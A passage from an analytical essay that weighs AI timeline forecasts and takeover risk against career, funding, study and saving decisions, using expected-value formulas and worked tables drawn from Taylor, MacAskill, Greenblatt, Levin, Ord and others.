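For Taylor's first column, the product is 0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50 = 0.210. Both authors set a fifth factor, the chance of a nearly ideal future if people avoid all these failures, at 1 for every date because neither had a strong view on how it varies.

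Taylor and MacAskill both give 2035 the highest value. Using the printed figures, V for 2035 is 1.29 times V for 2027 for Taylor and 1.54 times for MacAskill. With unrounded figures, the ratios are 1.31 and 1.56.

Taylor's figures for 2045 multiply to 0.157, not the printed 0.14, so either the total is wrong or one of her percentages is a misprint. Correcting the total lowers her ratio of 2035 to 2045 from 1.93 to 1.75. MacAskill's 2045 total is also slightly off, and correcting it raises his ratio from 1.58 to 1.62. With these corrections, 2035 still ranks first for both.

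Taylor shows how she calculated the first row. For 2027 she gives the United States an 85% chance of a decisive advantage and China 10%. She puts the risk of extreme concentration of power at 22% if the United States has the advantage and about 50% if China has it. The total risk is 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.237, which leaves the 76% in the table. For 2045 she lowers the risk under an American advantage to 7% but raises the chance of a Chinese advantage to 50%, and the two changes roughly cancel.

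The bottom two rows are much less well supported, and they produce most of the difference between 2027 and 2035. If those rows were the same for both dates, V in 2035 would be only 1.04 times its 2027 value on Taylor's figures and 1.06 times on MacAskill's. Taylor calls her numbers in these rows "illegible guesses", and MacAskill says he feels particularly unconfident about the last one. Concentration of power affects the third row as well as the first, because a group of a hundred rulers is less likely than a whole electorate to include people with good values. Nobody has a good way to estimate the size of that effect.

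The low value for 2045 depends on similar guesses. The note attributes it mainly to the growing influence of authoritarian governments, especially China's. If a Chinese advantage carried the same risk of concentrated power as an American one, Taylor's V for 2045 would rise from 0.157 to 0.197, still the lowest of her three. Changing her 40% in the last row to the 55% she gives for 2035 would raise it more, putting 2045 slightly above 2027.

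Taylor and MacAskill admit that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on a different day, could easily have made 2027 the best of the three. They first expected later dates to have the highest value, because very early ones seemed so chaotic, but changed their minds partly because they realized they had not fully considered China's growing chances. They regard the conceptual point that V belongs in the calculation as their main one. The numbers support that point well, but they are only weak evidence for favoring 2035 over 2027.

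Taylor and MacAskill also disagree by a factor of four or five about how good the future will be. This doesn't show up in comparisons between dates, because each author's general optimism or pessimism cancels out, but it matters a great deal when choosing between work to raise S and work to raise V. If S is 0.8 and V is 0.21, Taylor's estimate for 2027, raising V by one percentage point is worth nearly four times as much (0.8/0.21) as raising S by one point. On MacAskill's estimate, it is worth 18 times as much. A point of V may be harder to gain, however.

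### Adding the probabilities

The note leaves out how likely each date is, so its ratios cannot settle a decision. With p again standing for a scenario's probability, let R be the cut in takeover risk that a person could achieve in it. Work aimed at 2027 is better than work aimed at 2035 if

p(2027) × R(2027) × V(2027) > p(2035) × R(2035) × V(2035).

Rearranging gives the break-even condition:

R(2027)/R(2035) > [p(2035)/p(2027)] × [V(2035)/V(2027)].

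If the two scenarios are equally likely, only the values matter. Someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should then aim at 2027 only if they could cut it there by more than 1.31 points on Taylor's figures, or 1.56 on MacAskill's. Other probabilities change the requirement in proportion:

| 2035 scenario's probability relative to 2027's | Required risk ratio, Taylor | Required risk ratio, MacAskill |
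|---|---|---|
| Half as likely | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Equally likely | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 1.5 times as likely | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 4 times as likely | 5.2 | 6.3 |

To use the table, a person must decide which years each scenario covers. Someone who takes "2027" literally, with only about a year left before it ends, might give it a 10% probability and the following decade 40%, so the last row applies. If "2027" stands for the next five years and "2035" for the seven or so after that, the probabilities are roughly 20% and 30% under Ord's forecast for transformative AI, so the third row applies.

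The probabilities can therefore matter more than everything in the note. The ratios Taylor and MacAskill calculate differ by only a fifth, but changing the definition of "soon" can more than double the required cut in risk.

### Advice for workers, funders and long-run projects

Taylor and MacAskill think work on AI takeover risk has the most effect if AI automates its own research two to ten years from now. They recommend that researchers and policymakers focus on the early part of that range if they already know the field and can start at once. Such people will be scarce if change comes soon, because there will be no time to train more. If change comes later, the work will be less neglected, and each person will have less remaining risk to reduce.

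The 2026 estimate's advice to funders is to aim closer to 2035. Spending tens of billions of dollars well takes time, since new organisations have to hire and train people. A slower intelligence explosion might also give funders a long period in which they could pay for large numbers of human-level AI researchers. A funder able to spend only a fifth of its money well by 2027 would achieve far less if the explosion came early, however urgent the problem.

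The note also says that a later deadline leaves time for funding and the number of people working on the problem to grow. The effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways to do good and supplies much of the money for AI safety, has grown by 10 to 25% a year. Eight more years at those rates would make it 2.1 to 6 times as large. But an individual funder has less reason to wait than this growth suggests. If a fund doubles while all other funding also doubles, its share of the total stays the same, and with logarithmic returns it reduces risk by no more than before. The better reason for funders to wait is that there will be more good projects to pay for.

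For people trying to improve V, the note tentatively recommends planning for dates like 2045. Trajectory work is valuable only if people avoid takeover, and Taylor and MacAskill think avoiding it is more likely on longer timelines, because society will have had more time for safety research and a slower explosion makes it easier to use weaker, trusted AI systems to monitor stronger ones. However, present models acquire a deep understanding of human values by learning from human writing, which may make them unusually safe, and AI that arrives late is more likely to come from some other method.

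This recommendation depends heavily on the level of takeover risk. If the risk is 20% in the 2027 scenario, S is 0.8, so even if the risk fell to zero by 2045, trajectory work would be only 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as valuable. If the risk in 2027 is 50%, trajectory work could be up to twice as valuable.

Taylor and MacAskill are unsure whether people could add more to V on longer timelines. Researchers would understand the problems better, since they have analysed dangers such as AI-assisted coups in depth only in the last few years. But many people in AI safety now work at or with the leading companies, and they would probably lose their influence over AI development if a government took it over or China moved ahead. The case for 2045 therefore depends on a modest advantage in S, which a modest difference in probability could outweigh.

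### The case for most people to focus on short timelines

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reached a different conclusion in a reply to Ord's essay on broad timelines. He agreed with Ord that people should take a wide range of dates seriously, but thought that most people, or at least most of the field's best labour, should focus on the early dates.

Some of his reasons concern leverage. Besides neglectedness, he points out that people can target their work more accurately if change comes soon, because AI and the world will have changed less by then. He also thinks that short timelines are riskier, and that most kinds of work have more leverage in riskier worlds. His last reason is that people make fewer mistakes when they think about something close and concrete.

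Greenblatt also gives early dates a high probability. In the reply, he put the chance of full automation of AI research at perhaps 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. Taylor and MacAskill use the same threshold, so his figures can go directly into the break-even condition. If half the probability falls within five years, no later period can be more likely than the early one. The required ratio of risk cuts is then at most 1.3 or 1.6, and a researcher who could start immediately might well exceed it.

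However, Greenblatt (2026), in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, raised his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%, and described his guesses as unstable. If the medium scenario stays at 40%, raising the early scenario from 15% to 30% lowers the required ratio on Taylor's figures from 3.5 to 1.7. This change in one person's forecast has a greater effect than the whole difference in V between 2027 and 2035.

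He also expects early-scenario work to be more useful in a late scenario than late-scenario work would be in an early one, which is the argument that lowered the break-even probability from 0.2 to 0.15 in the example at the start. Delaney argues that someone who prepares for early change still has time to make a new plan if it doesn't come, while someone who prepares for late change may learn too late that it is coming early. One exception is building a movement, which takes many years in sequence, so a person who puts it off until early change has failed to happen cannot get those years back. Early-scenario work can also do harm in a late scenario. For example, a company might race to build advanced AI because it expects others to do so soon anyway, and bring the date forward.

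The counterargument Greenblatt finds most persuasive is that a large share of the work should go to improving the future rather than preventing takeover, and that work on improving the future has more leverage on longer timelines. He currently accepts neither claim but is very uncertain about both. MacAskill's low estimates of V support the first. Greenblatt's forecast makes the second less of a threat to his advice than it seems. Suppose he gave 50% to the next five years and 20% to dates after 2040. If a person could add equally to V in either period, the early period would still have more weight unless its takeover risk was above 60%. Reversing the advice would require showing that people can add much more to V on long timelines, which Taylor and MacAskill leave open.

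### When more risk means more leverage

Greenblatt's claim that effort has more effect in riskier worlds is true only up to some level of risk. One more researcher will probably not prevent a catastrophe that is almost certain, though there is also little risk left to reduce when catastrophe is very unlikely.

A simple model describes this. Suppose people avoid catastrophe if their preparations reach a certain standard, but nobody knows how high the standard is. If a middling standard is more likely than a very low or very high one, the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as preparations improve. It rises slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again near certainty. The usual formula for such a curve is the logistic function. If q is the chance of catastrophe and x measures progress,

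1 − q = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The slope of the curve gives the value of a little more progress. Differentiating with respect to x gives

e⁻ˣ/(1 + e⁻ˣ)² = [1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)] × [e⁻ˣ/(1 + e⁻ˣ)] = (1 − q) × q.

On this curve, each unit of progress multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, whatever the starting odds. The table shows the effect of work that raises those odds by 10%.

| Chance of catastrophe, q | q(1 − q) | Gain in the chance of success |
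|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 points |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.8 points |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.4 points |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.9 points |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 points |

The same work does nearly three times as much good when the chance of catastrophe is 50% as when it is 10% or 90%. The essay *Success without dignity* uses this reasoning against despair. It argues that the outcome could still go many ways, so every improvement helps, whereas improvements would have little effect if catastrophe were almost certain.

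If early change is the riskier of the two, the model can favour either scenario. Suppose catastrophe has a 40% chance if change is early and 10% if it is late. The values of q(1 − q) are 0.24 and 0.09, and early-scenario work has 2.7 times the effect. A pessimist who puts the chances at 95% and 60% gets 0.0475 and 0.24, which makes late-scenario work five times as effective. The general rule follows from subtracting one value from the other:

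q₁(1 − q₁) − q₂(1 − q₂) = (q₁ − q₂) × (1 − q₁ − q₂).

The riskier scenario has the greater effect as long as the two risks add up to less than 100%.

This explains how two arguments in Delaney's list can seem to contradict each other even though each follows correctly from its own estimate of the risk. People who think catastrophe is unlikely may conclude that most of the danger lies in unusually early change, and that they should focus on that case. When q is small, q(1 − q) is nearly equal to q, so effort should go where the danger is greatest. People who think catastrophe is very likely may conclude that humanity survives mainly if change comes late, and that they should prepare for that case. When q is close to 1, q(1 − q) is nearly equal to 1 − q, so effort should go where survival is most likely.

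An estimate near 50% does not always put someone on the steep part of the curve. Someone might give even odds to two theories, one in which AI is easy to control and q is 0.1, and another in which it is nearly impossible to control and q is 0.9. Their overall estimate is 0.5, but extra work has an effect of 0.09 under either theory, not 0.25. The higher figure applies only if they believe the outcome is still open, rather than nearly settled in a direction they don't know.

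The curve also depends on how difficult people believe the problem is. In Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic model for problems of unknown difficulty, an extra person-year has the same effect in a riskier scenario as in a safer one if both have the same total effort and the same range of possible difficulties, measured in powers of ten, and the total falls within that range. Not knowing how difficult the problem is therefore isn't enough to support Greenblatt's claim about risk, which also requires believing that success is more likely to depend on moderate efforts than on tiny or enormous ones.

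The S-curve can be combined with the earlier estimates. If k is how far a person's work shifts the odds of success, the full weight of a scenario for takeover work is

p × k × q(1 − q) × V.

Neglectedness affects the estimate through k. Suppose p and k are the same for both dates, and takeover risk is 30% in the 2027 scenario and 20% in the 2035 one. The ratio of effects is then 0.21/0.16 = 1.31, which equals Taylor's break-even value. The two dates are therefore equally good on her figures, while 2035 is better on MacAskill's figures. Ordinary disagreements about any of the four factors would be enough to change which date is better.

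### Different work from the same forecast

Everyone may share the same p, q and V, but k depends on what each person knows, whom they can influence and how soon they can start. Delaney concludes that people at leading AI companies and in important government posts should concentrate more on very early change, and secondary school pupils more on later change, even if they all have the same forecast.

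Here is an example with invented leverages. All three people give early, medium and late change probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%.

| | Leverage: early, medium, late | Scenario weight: early, medium, late | Best focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher at an AI company | 6, 3, 1 | 1.8, 1.2, 0.3 | Early |
| Large funder | 2, 5, 3 | 0.6, 2.0, 0.9 | Medium |
| Secondary school pupil | 0.2, 2, 4 | 0.06, 0.8, 1.2 | Late |

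The researcher's influence may not last, because another company or a government might take the lead. The pupil has almost none yet but could have a good deal in twenty years. Neither would learn much from copying the other's choice of work.

As a compromise, Delaney suggests that the field as a whole lean early and plan for roughly the 30th-percentile date, the date before which AI has a 30% chance of arriving. On Ord's forecast this is about 2033. Delaney calls the rule very simplistic and says that in theory people should weigh their effect across every date. The field's average focus is also a poor guide for an individual. The pupil in the table would have a weight of 0.06 in the early scenario, and no plausible change in the shared forecast would make that scenario the best one for the pupil to focus on.

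People who coordinate may do best by giving someone a task that isn't their strongest. Suppose a field needs one person on each scenario. An experienced researcher would achieve 4 on the early scenario or 3 on the late one. A government adviser whose post ends in 2028 would achieve 3 or 1. If both follow their own strengths, they both choose the early scenario. If the researcher takes the early scenario and the adviser takes the late one, the total is 4 + 1 = 5. If they swap, it is 3 + 3 = 6. The researcher should therefore take the late scenario, despite being better at early work and better than the adviser at both, because moving from early to late work loses 1 for the researcher and 2 for the adviser.

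## A two-year degree and a five-year book

Someone who starts a master's degree in January 2027 gives up two years of work now in return for more influence later. If AI transforms the world in 2029, they will have spent most of the time before then studying. Trevor Levin works through this choice in *Timelines to what?*, and his answer changes twice as he improves the method.

He imagines a person who could take an entry-level job in AI policy now or study public policy first. The degree lasts until December 2028. From then until the end of 2036, the person achieves 40% more each year than they would have without it. The boost then ends, because employers care more about the rest of the person's career than about the degree. Apart from this, their impact is the same every year. The unit below is one year of work without the degree.

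### Three forecasts and three answers

Suppose the person plans around a single date for transformative AI, the end of 2033. Starting work now gives them seven years before it arrives. Studying first leaves five years at 1.4 times the impact, and 5 × 1.4 = 7, so the options tie.

The tie depends on the exact date. If AI arrives T years after January 2027, the degree is better when 1.4(T − 2) > T, which simplifies to T > 7. Levin largely defers on timelines to Ryan Greenblatt, whose median date for full automation of AI research is about March 2031. Planning for that date gives 4.2 years of impact without the degree and 3.1 with it.

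A distribution of dates is better than a single date. Levin divides the future into four-year periods that match US presidential terms, and finds that the degree barely wins. The same calculation is easy to repeat with the forecasts of Daniel Kokotajlo and Toby Ord. The table assumes that AI arrives, on average, halfway through a period and that work done after it arrives has no value.

| AI arrives | Impact without the degree | Impact with it | Probability, Kokotajlo | Probability, Ord (approximate) |
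|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–28 | 1 | 0 | 28% | 9% |
| 2029–32 | 4 | 2.8 | 35% | 18% |
| 2033–36 | 8 | 8.4 | 13% | 17% |
| After 2036 | 10 | 11.2 | 24% | 56% |

On Kokotajlo's forecast, the expected impact is 5.1 without the degree and 4.8 with it. On Ord's, it is 7.8 without it and 8.2 with it. The margins are small because the degree's advantage ends in 2036, which limits the gain to 1.2 years' worth of work even if AI never arrives. A student who graduates just as AI arrives loses two full years of work.

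Levin then objects to treating the arrival of AI as a deadline. He expects people to make many of the most important decisions shortly before or after AI becomes dangerous, and others later, when they settle how to use what it can do. He therefore asks how the importance of these decisions is spread over time, which he calls a distribution of decision importance. In a conversation with him, Greenblatt endorsed placing roughly 15% of the importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–32, 20% in 2033–36 and 40% after 2036. This distribution falls much later than Greenblatt's forecast for the technology.

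The person's impact in each period is now multiplied by that period's share. The years after 2036 add the same amount to both options, so they can be left out:

without the degree: 0.15 + 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.60

with the degree: 1.4 × (0.25 + 0.20) = 0.63.

The degree is still the better choice, by slightly more than before. The person loses the 15% of importance that falls during their studies and gains 40% of the 45% that falls in the following eight years, which is 18%.

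Both methods make an extreme assumption about how useful a policy worker will be once AI can do most research. The table of arrival dates gives the person's work after that point no value, while the decision-importance calculation gives it full value, even though AI systems might by then draft laws and brief ministers. If AI reduced the person's usefulness by more than a sixth throughout 2029–36, the degree's gain would fall from 0.18 to below 0.15, and the degree would again be the worse choice.

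### Adding leverage

Finally, Levin considers when one person's work has the most effect. He accepts Greenblatt's arguments that early scenarios are more neglected and easier to prepare for, so he multiplies the importance of the period before 2029 by 3 and that of the period after 2036 by 1/3. He then divides the results by their new total, 103.3, to convert them back into percentages.

| | Before 2029 | 2029–32 | 2033–36 | After 2036 |
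|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision importance | 15% | 25% | 20% | 40% |
| Leverage multiplier | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Product | 45 | 25 | 20 | 13.3 |
| Share of the total | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% |

Without the degree, the person now scores 0.87, the sum of the first three shares. With it, they score 1.4 × 0.436, or 0.61. Levin concludes that it is better to start work at once, though less effectively, than to take the degree first.

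This reversal happens with a multiplier far below 3. If m is the multiplier for the years before 2029, the two options are equal when 0.15m = 0.18, so m = 1.2. Anyone who thinks that work in 2027 and 2028 has 25% more effect than work in the following eight years should skip the degree. The multiplier of 1/3 doesn't affect the choice, because the degree adds nothing after 2036.

The factor of 3 has weak support. Levin took it from an internal survey that his employer, the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, ran in 2024. He "crudely" adapted the median answers to a slightly different question, and says the figures may be totally wrong, though he finds the arguments for higher and lower ratios about equally good. The gap between 0.87 and 0.61 therefore deserves little trust. But to make this choice, a person only needs to know whether the true multiplier is above 1.2.

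Details of the degree matter more. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the rest of Levin's example.

| Version of the degree | Multiplier at which the options tie |
|---|---|
| As Levin describes it | 1.2 |
| The 40% advantage continues after 2036 | 1.6 |
| The student keeps half their impact while studying | 2.4 |
| The degree doubles yearly impact | 3.0 |
| The degree takes one year and still adds 40% | 4.0 |

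With a multiplier of 3, a one-year course with the same benefit is worth taking, but a two-year course is worth taking only if it at least doubles what the person can achieve. Someone who can intern in a legislature during term, or write papers that officials read, may also be close to the break-even point. The 40% is probably the hardest input for most applicants to estimate. It might be much higher for someone who wants a job that requires a master's, and close to zero for someone who already has a good offer.

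Levin doesn't conclude that nobody should take a master's. He thinks the AI safety field may already divide its effort roughly in line with his weighted figures. He is on a four-year leave from a master's programme and says he probably won't go back.

### Ord's five-year book

Ord is more favourable to slow work in his essay for Forethought. His example is a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have a real effect. The author has to plan it, find a publisher, write it and wait for publication, then wait another year or more for enough people to read it and act. After *The Precipice*, his book on threats to humanity's survival, Ord thought there was no longer time to write another.

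He now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. He forecasts only a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives first, so even a book that would be useless in that case keeps 80% of the expected value it would have had if AI were not a concern. If writing the book would otherwise have been the author's best option, it may well still be the best after losing a fifth of its value.

The 80% figure compares the book with the same book in a world without AI risk. Unlike Levin's totals, it leaves out what the author could have done in the meantime. Judged the same way, Levin's degree also looks safe. On Ord's forecast there is only about a 9% chance that AI arrives before the student graduates, so the degree keeps 91% of its value. It does badly in Levin's comparison because the student could instead take a job that starts two years sooner and is 71% as good per year (1/1.4) as work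 after the degree.

Suppose the author could instead do a quick project that is useful whenever AI arrives. If work has the same effect in all scenarios, the book's expected value is 0.8 times its value if it comes out in time, so that value must be at least 1/0.8 = 1.25 times the quick project's. If work has three times the effect when AI arrives within five years, the quick project has an expected value of 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 = 1.4 times its value when AI arrives later, and the book must be worth at least 1.4/0.8 = 1.75 times that later value. The same calculation for a ten-year project would use the roughly 57% chance, on Ord's forecast, that AI takes more than ten years to arrive.

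| Time until the project pays off | Required advantage, equal leverage | Required advantage, triple leverage in the first five years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.25 times | 1.75 times |
| 10 years | 1.75 times | 2.4 times |

Most of the disagreement now disappears. Under similar leverage, Levin's degree has to double the person's impact, but it only multiplies it by 1.4. Ord's book has to be 1.75 times as good as the alternative. Ord expects many slow projects to meet their thresholds, because a person's best option is often several times better than their second best. He guesses that a best option that takes five to ten years to produce results will still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

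The 80% figure also somewhat overstates the book's value, because it is right only if the whole benefit comes in the fifth year. People keep reading a good book for much longer, and Ord still meets people who tell him *The Precipice* brought them into the field. If a book's influence were spread evenly over the ten years after the fifth, the chance that AI had not yet arrived would fall from 80% to a little under 50% over that period. The book would then keep about 60% of its value, and the required advantage with equal leverage would rise from 1.25 to about 1.7.

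Ord's main reason for keeping slow projects is that some of them grow by themselves. In 2009 he and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members promise to give part of their income to effective charities. More than 10,000 people have joined, and Ord estimates that together they have had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone. About ten years ago Allan Dafoe told Ord he was trying to start a field called AI governance, a term Ord did not recognise. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments want to hire them. Ord also lists PhDs, basic research, training students and rising through a large organisation.

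These examples show how large the benefit can be but give little evidence of how often it occurs. Ord chose them because they succeeded, and most people who try to found a movement or a field do not end up with 10,000 members. If one attempt in fifty succeeds and a success is worth a thousand ordinary projects, the expected value is twenty times that of an ordinary project, far above any threshold in the table. If only one in a thousand succeeds, the expected values are equal, and the choice depends on the AI discount. A person considering such a project needs an estimate of the success rate much more than a better AI timeline.

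### Urgent work first, slow work later

The choice between urgent and slow work is often really a choice about which to do first. In Levin's example, a person could take the job in 2027 and enrol in 2029 if the world still looks much the same. Suppose the importance of 2029–32 is spread evenly over those years and the degree's advantage still ends in 2036. The totals, before converting to percentages, are:

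| | Equal leverage | Triple leverage before 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Never take the degree | 0.600 | 0.900 |
| Study in 2027–28 | 0.630 | 0.630 |
| Study in 2029–30 | 0.605 | 0.905 |

Waiting is never much worse than the best option, whichever value of leverage is right. It is probably better than it looks in the table, because by 2029 the person will know whether AI research has been automated. If it hasn't, more of the important decisions will still be ahead, and there will be more time to use the degree.

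A general rule covers other cases. Let p be the chance that rapid change comes within the next two years, E the value of urgent work if it does, and D the value that the slow project loses by starting two years late. If each kind of work is useless in the other's scenario, the person should do the urgent work first when

p × E > (1 − p) × D.

This formula doesn't include the full value of the slow project. Even the most valuable project of a person's life may be the right one to postpone if delay would reduce its value only slightly.

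If AGI marks the start of rapid change, the forecast of a 10% yearly chance of AGI until 2030 implies a 19% chance that rapid change starts within two years. Suppose urgent work is worth 4 if change comes in that time. If it doesn't, a slow project is worth 3 if started now and 2.5 if started in two years. Doing the urgent work first then adds 0.19 × 4 = 0.76 in expected value and loses 0.81 × 0.5, or about 0.41, by delaying the slow project. Urgent work first therefore has the higher expected value unless the delay reduces the slow project's value by more than about 31%.

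A movement is one project that might lose that much. If it grows by 20% a year, starting two years late leaves it 31% smaller at every later date, since 1 − 1/1.2² = 0.31. The loss is larger when growth is faster. Giving What We Can grew from two founders to 10,000 members in 17 years, an average of about 65% a year, and at that rate a two-year delay would leave a movement 63% smaller. But a late start matters much less once a movement has levelled off.

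Phillip Isola, who supervises PhD students at MIT, argues in *On the Value of Doing a PhD in the Age of AI* (2026) that the time a person needs to become an expert depends on the human brain and will stay about the same however good AI becomes. If it takes 10,000 hours to understand a subject now, someone who postpones it will probably still need about 10,000 hours. But AI may soon produce a dataset or a piece of software in a small fraction of the time it takes now. Other things being equal, a person should start early on whatever AI is least likely to speed up.

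Delaney points out that preparing for early change leaves time to make a new plan, which is another reason to start with urgent work. Someone who starts with the slow project and hopes to switch in an emergency needs warning, but Ord thinks uncertainty about timelines is unlikely to clear up until the events are already happening. Even a student who could leave a course within weeks would need longer than that to build contacts in government.

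Levin points out that a slow investment can prepare someone for a range of outcomes. If AI comes late, a master's is useful in many possible worlds, whereas researchers preparing for late AI have to guess what the technology will look like by then. Uncertainty therefore reduces the value of a general qualification less than that of a specialised research programme that takes the same time.

A person who puts urgent work first may never reach the slow work. In 2029 they will apply the same formula, and if p hasn't changed, they will get the same answer. Whether they ever switch depends on the shape of the forecast. The table uses the values above, 4 for urgent work and a loss of 0.5 from waiting.

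| Forecast | Chance of rapid change within two years | Gain from urgent work | Cost of delaying slow work | Do first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year, until 2030 | 19% | 0.76 | 0.41 | Urgent |
| 3% a year, after 2030 | 6% | 0.24 | 0.47 | Slow |
| Ord, next few years | 9% | 0.34 | 0.46 | Slow |
| Ord, 2031 to 2038 | 13% | 0.50 | 0.44 | Urgent |

Someone who expects progress to slow after 2030 should do the urgent work now and the slow work in the 2030s. Someone who shares Ord's forecast should do the slow work now and the urgent work in the 2030s, because his yearly chance of transformative AI rises in that decade. Both would be acting reasonably, though both might describe their timelines as "sometime in the next fifteen years". The leverage values are invented, and a higher value for urgent work would rank that work first in every row.

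### Academic careers in 2026

A PhD takes longer than Levin's degree, and a university career then requires a postdoc and a search for a permanent post. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a scientist at Anthropic who helped invent the diffusion models behind many image generators, thinks many young researchers have not adjusted this plan to their own beliefs about AI. He spoke about this in June 2026 at Stanford Data Science's *2026 Conference on Physics and AI (PAI26)*.

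Sohl-Dickstein (2025) gives his reasoning in full in an earlier version of the talk, *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days of the Anthropocene*. He recalls a graduate student who expected AGI in about three years but, later in the same conversation, described plans to finish a PhD in two years, take a postdoc and then look for faculty jobs. Sohl-Dickstein told his audience that if half their brain believes in a transformation, the whole brain has to believe it.

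The student's plan may be less inconsistent than it sounds. Someone whose median estimate for AGI is three years away still gives later dates a 50% chance, and a graduate student may have little influence over the next three years but a good deal after a postdoc. The plan would then make sense for the scenario in which the student can do the most. It would be inconsistent if the student were nearly certain of the date, or if they chose none of their next three years of work with AGI in mind.

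Sohl-Dickstein's advice on choosing projects is more convincing. He warns against spending two years on a result that a newer model could then produce in three days. He recommends short, targeted projects in fairly large teams, and research that gets more useful as AI improves. He regrets that this discourages open-ended exploration. His own work changed quickly between the two talks. In 2025 he compared Claude to a graduate student who was brilliant in some ways and incompetent in others. By June 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *Anthropic科学家：如果AGI三年内到来，读博士还有意义吗？* (2026), he hardly wrote or even read code, and he gave the model broad questions, whereas a year earlier he had checked every detail.

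He also argues that cautious career choices no longer make sense, because AI creates a level of risk that nobody can avoid and a person who chooses the safer path only gives up reward. In expected-value terms, a shared risk alone doesn't support that conclusion. Suppose an academic career has an 80% chance of a result worth 10, and a start-up a 30% chance of one worth 25. Their expected values are 8 and 7.5. If AI has a 50% chance of making either career worthless, the values become 4 and 3.75, and the academic career is still better. The same holds for someone who dislikes risk, since AI is equally likely to make either career worthless.

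The argument does work if AI threatens the safe path more than the risky one. If AI halves the chance of success only in academia, the comparison becomes 4 against 7.5. Sohl-Dickstein makes this stronger claim in his slides, warning that a researcher's present career path may not exist in ten or twenty years. But in the 2025 talk he said that universities might still have tenured professors for centuries, and that he was much less sure about how society would use AI than about what AI would be able to do.

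Some evidence on this comes from mathematics, the academic field in which AI has advanced most. In October 2026 Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, three doctoral students at MIT, published a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics. About 76% expected AI to make tenure-track jobs, the usual route to a permanent post, harder to get, and 7% expected the opposite. Although 81% had considered changing their plans because of AI, only 8% had already decided to.

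These answers are from before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, so the mood may now be worse. The respondents were also volunteers, and worried people were probably more likely to reply. Romero (2026) notes in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* that the question was whether the chance of staying had risen or fallen over the previous couple of months, and that the answers don't show what people will do. A fall from 95% to 90% counts the same as a fall from 95% to 10%.

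The respondents' reasons are more useful for a decision than the percentages. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026) describes one respondent who compared the $40,000 a year that a postdoc costs a university with $2,000 of AI use for a professor. Nearly 70% of respondents feared that money for pure mathematics would move to private AI companies. Another respondent's group had worked on a problem for months before explaining it to a visitor, who agreed to solve it with them without AI. A few days later he sent them a complete AI-generated proof.

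A PhD can also lose its value in a gradual scenario, if AI becomes good at the work the degree leads to. Ord's 80% leaves out this risk. Suppose there is an 80% chance that transformative AI has not arrived by the end of a five-year PhD and, if it hasn't, a 60% chance that the academic career is still as good as it looks today. If the career is otherwise worthless, its expected value is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 of what it looks like today, so the PhD must be about twice as good as a quick alternative. The first risk alone would require it to be 1.25 times as good. The 60% is invented, and the real figure will vary a lot between fields.

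In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) propose that mathematics departments rely less on publications when they hire, and more on talks, discussion, oral examinations and mentoring. They expect human mathematicians to be needed for understanding and judgment even when AI proves most theorems. But according to DeepTech, more than half of young mathematicians would rather leave the field if research consisted only of digesting and explaining AI's proofs, and some doubted that anyone would fund large numbers of people to do that.

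The computer scientist Julian Togelius was choosing among several hundred applicants for a new laboratory in November 2026. He finds that AI can now produce from a prompt the kind of solid, unexciting paper that used to be a respectable start to a PhD. He still wants students, because the more work AI does, the more its users have to understand to guide it (Togelius (2026), in *Advice for young researchers*). Isola makes a similar case and adds that a PhD student can change direction whenever the frontier of knowledge moves. If they are right, students should judge a PhD place by how much it teaches and how freely it lets them change topic, since the papers they write may soon be worth little. Both men have an interest in this view because they depend on a supply of students, just as Sohl-Dickstein's company depends on people believing that AI will soon be very powerful.

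A PhD can also provide more of its value during the course than Levin's degree does. Levin assigns no value to the two years of study themselves, which is reasonable for someone who wants only to influence policy. Isola tells students who work on cancer diagnosis that their results can save lives in the years before AI cures the disease, and that the wait may be ten times longer than forecast. Most mathematicians in the survey chose their subject to understand it deeply or to create and enjoy something beautiful. For people like them, a PhD that AI overtakes in its fifth year has already provided four years of what they wanted. However, about 77% of those surveyed said AI had made them less motivated to do research, so this value may be falling too.

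## Saving for retirement

Someone saving for retirement can change only how well off they will be in each scenario, whereas a policy worker or safety researcher may influence how AI develops. The saver's leverage in a scenario is the return on each dollar saved multiplied by how much an extra dollar would be worth to them in it. A tenfold return is nearly worthless to someone who already has everything they want, while a small return can matter a great deal to someone who has lost their income.

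### Four outcomes for a saver

Two scenarios, rapid and gradual change, are too few for this decision, because rapid change could make a saver rich, kill them or put them out of work. Four outcomes cover most of what matters. In gradual change, the saver retires at about the usual age and lives on savings and a pension. In general abundance, AI makes almost everything cheap, or governments share the new wealth widely, and private savings add little. In a catastrophe, everyone dies and the savings go unused. In the fourth, AI takes over the saver's job long before retirement and the government provides too little to live on, so savings have to replace wages.

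The numbers below are invented. Spending a unit now is worth 1 whatever happens later.

| Outcome | Probability | Return on a saved unit | Value of an extra unit | Leverage | Scenario weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual change | 0.50 | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.600 |
| General abundance | 0.25 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.025 |
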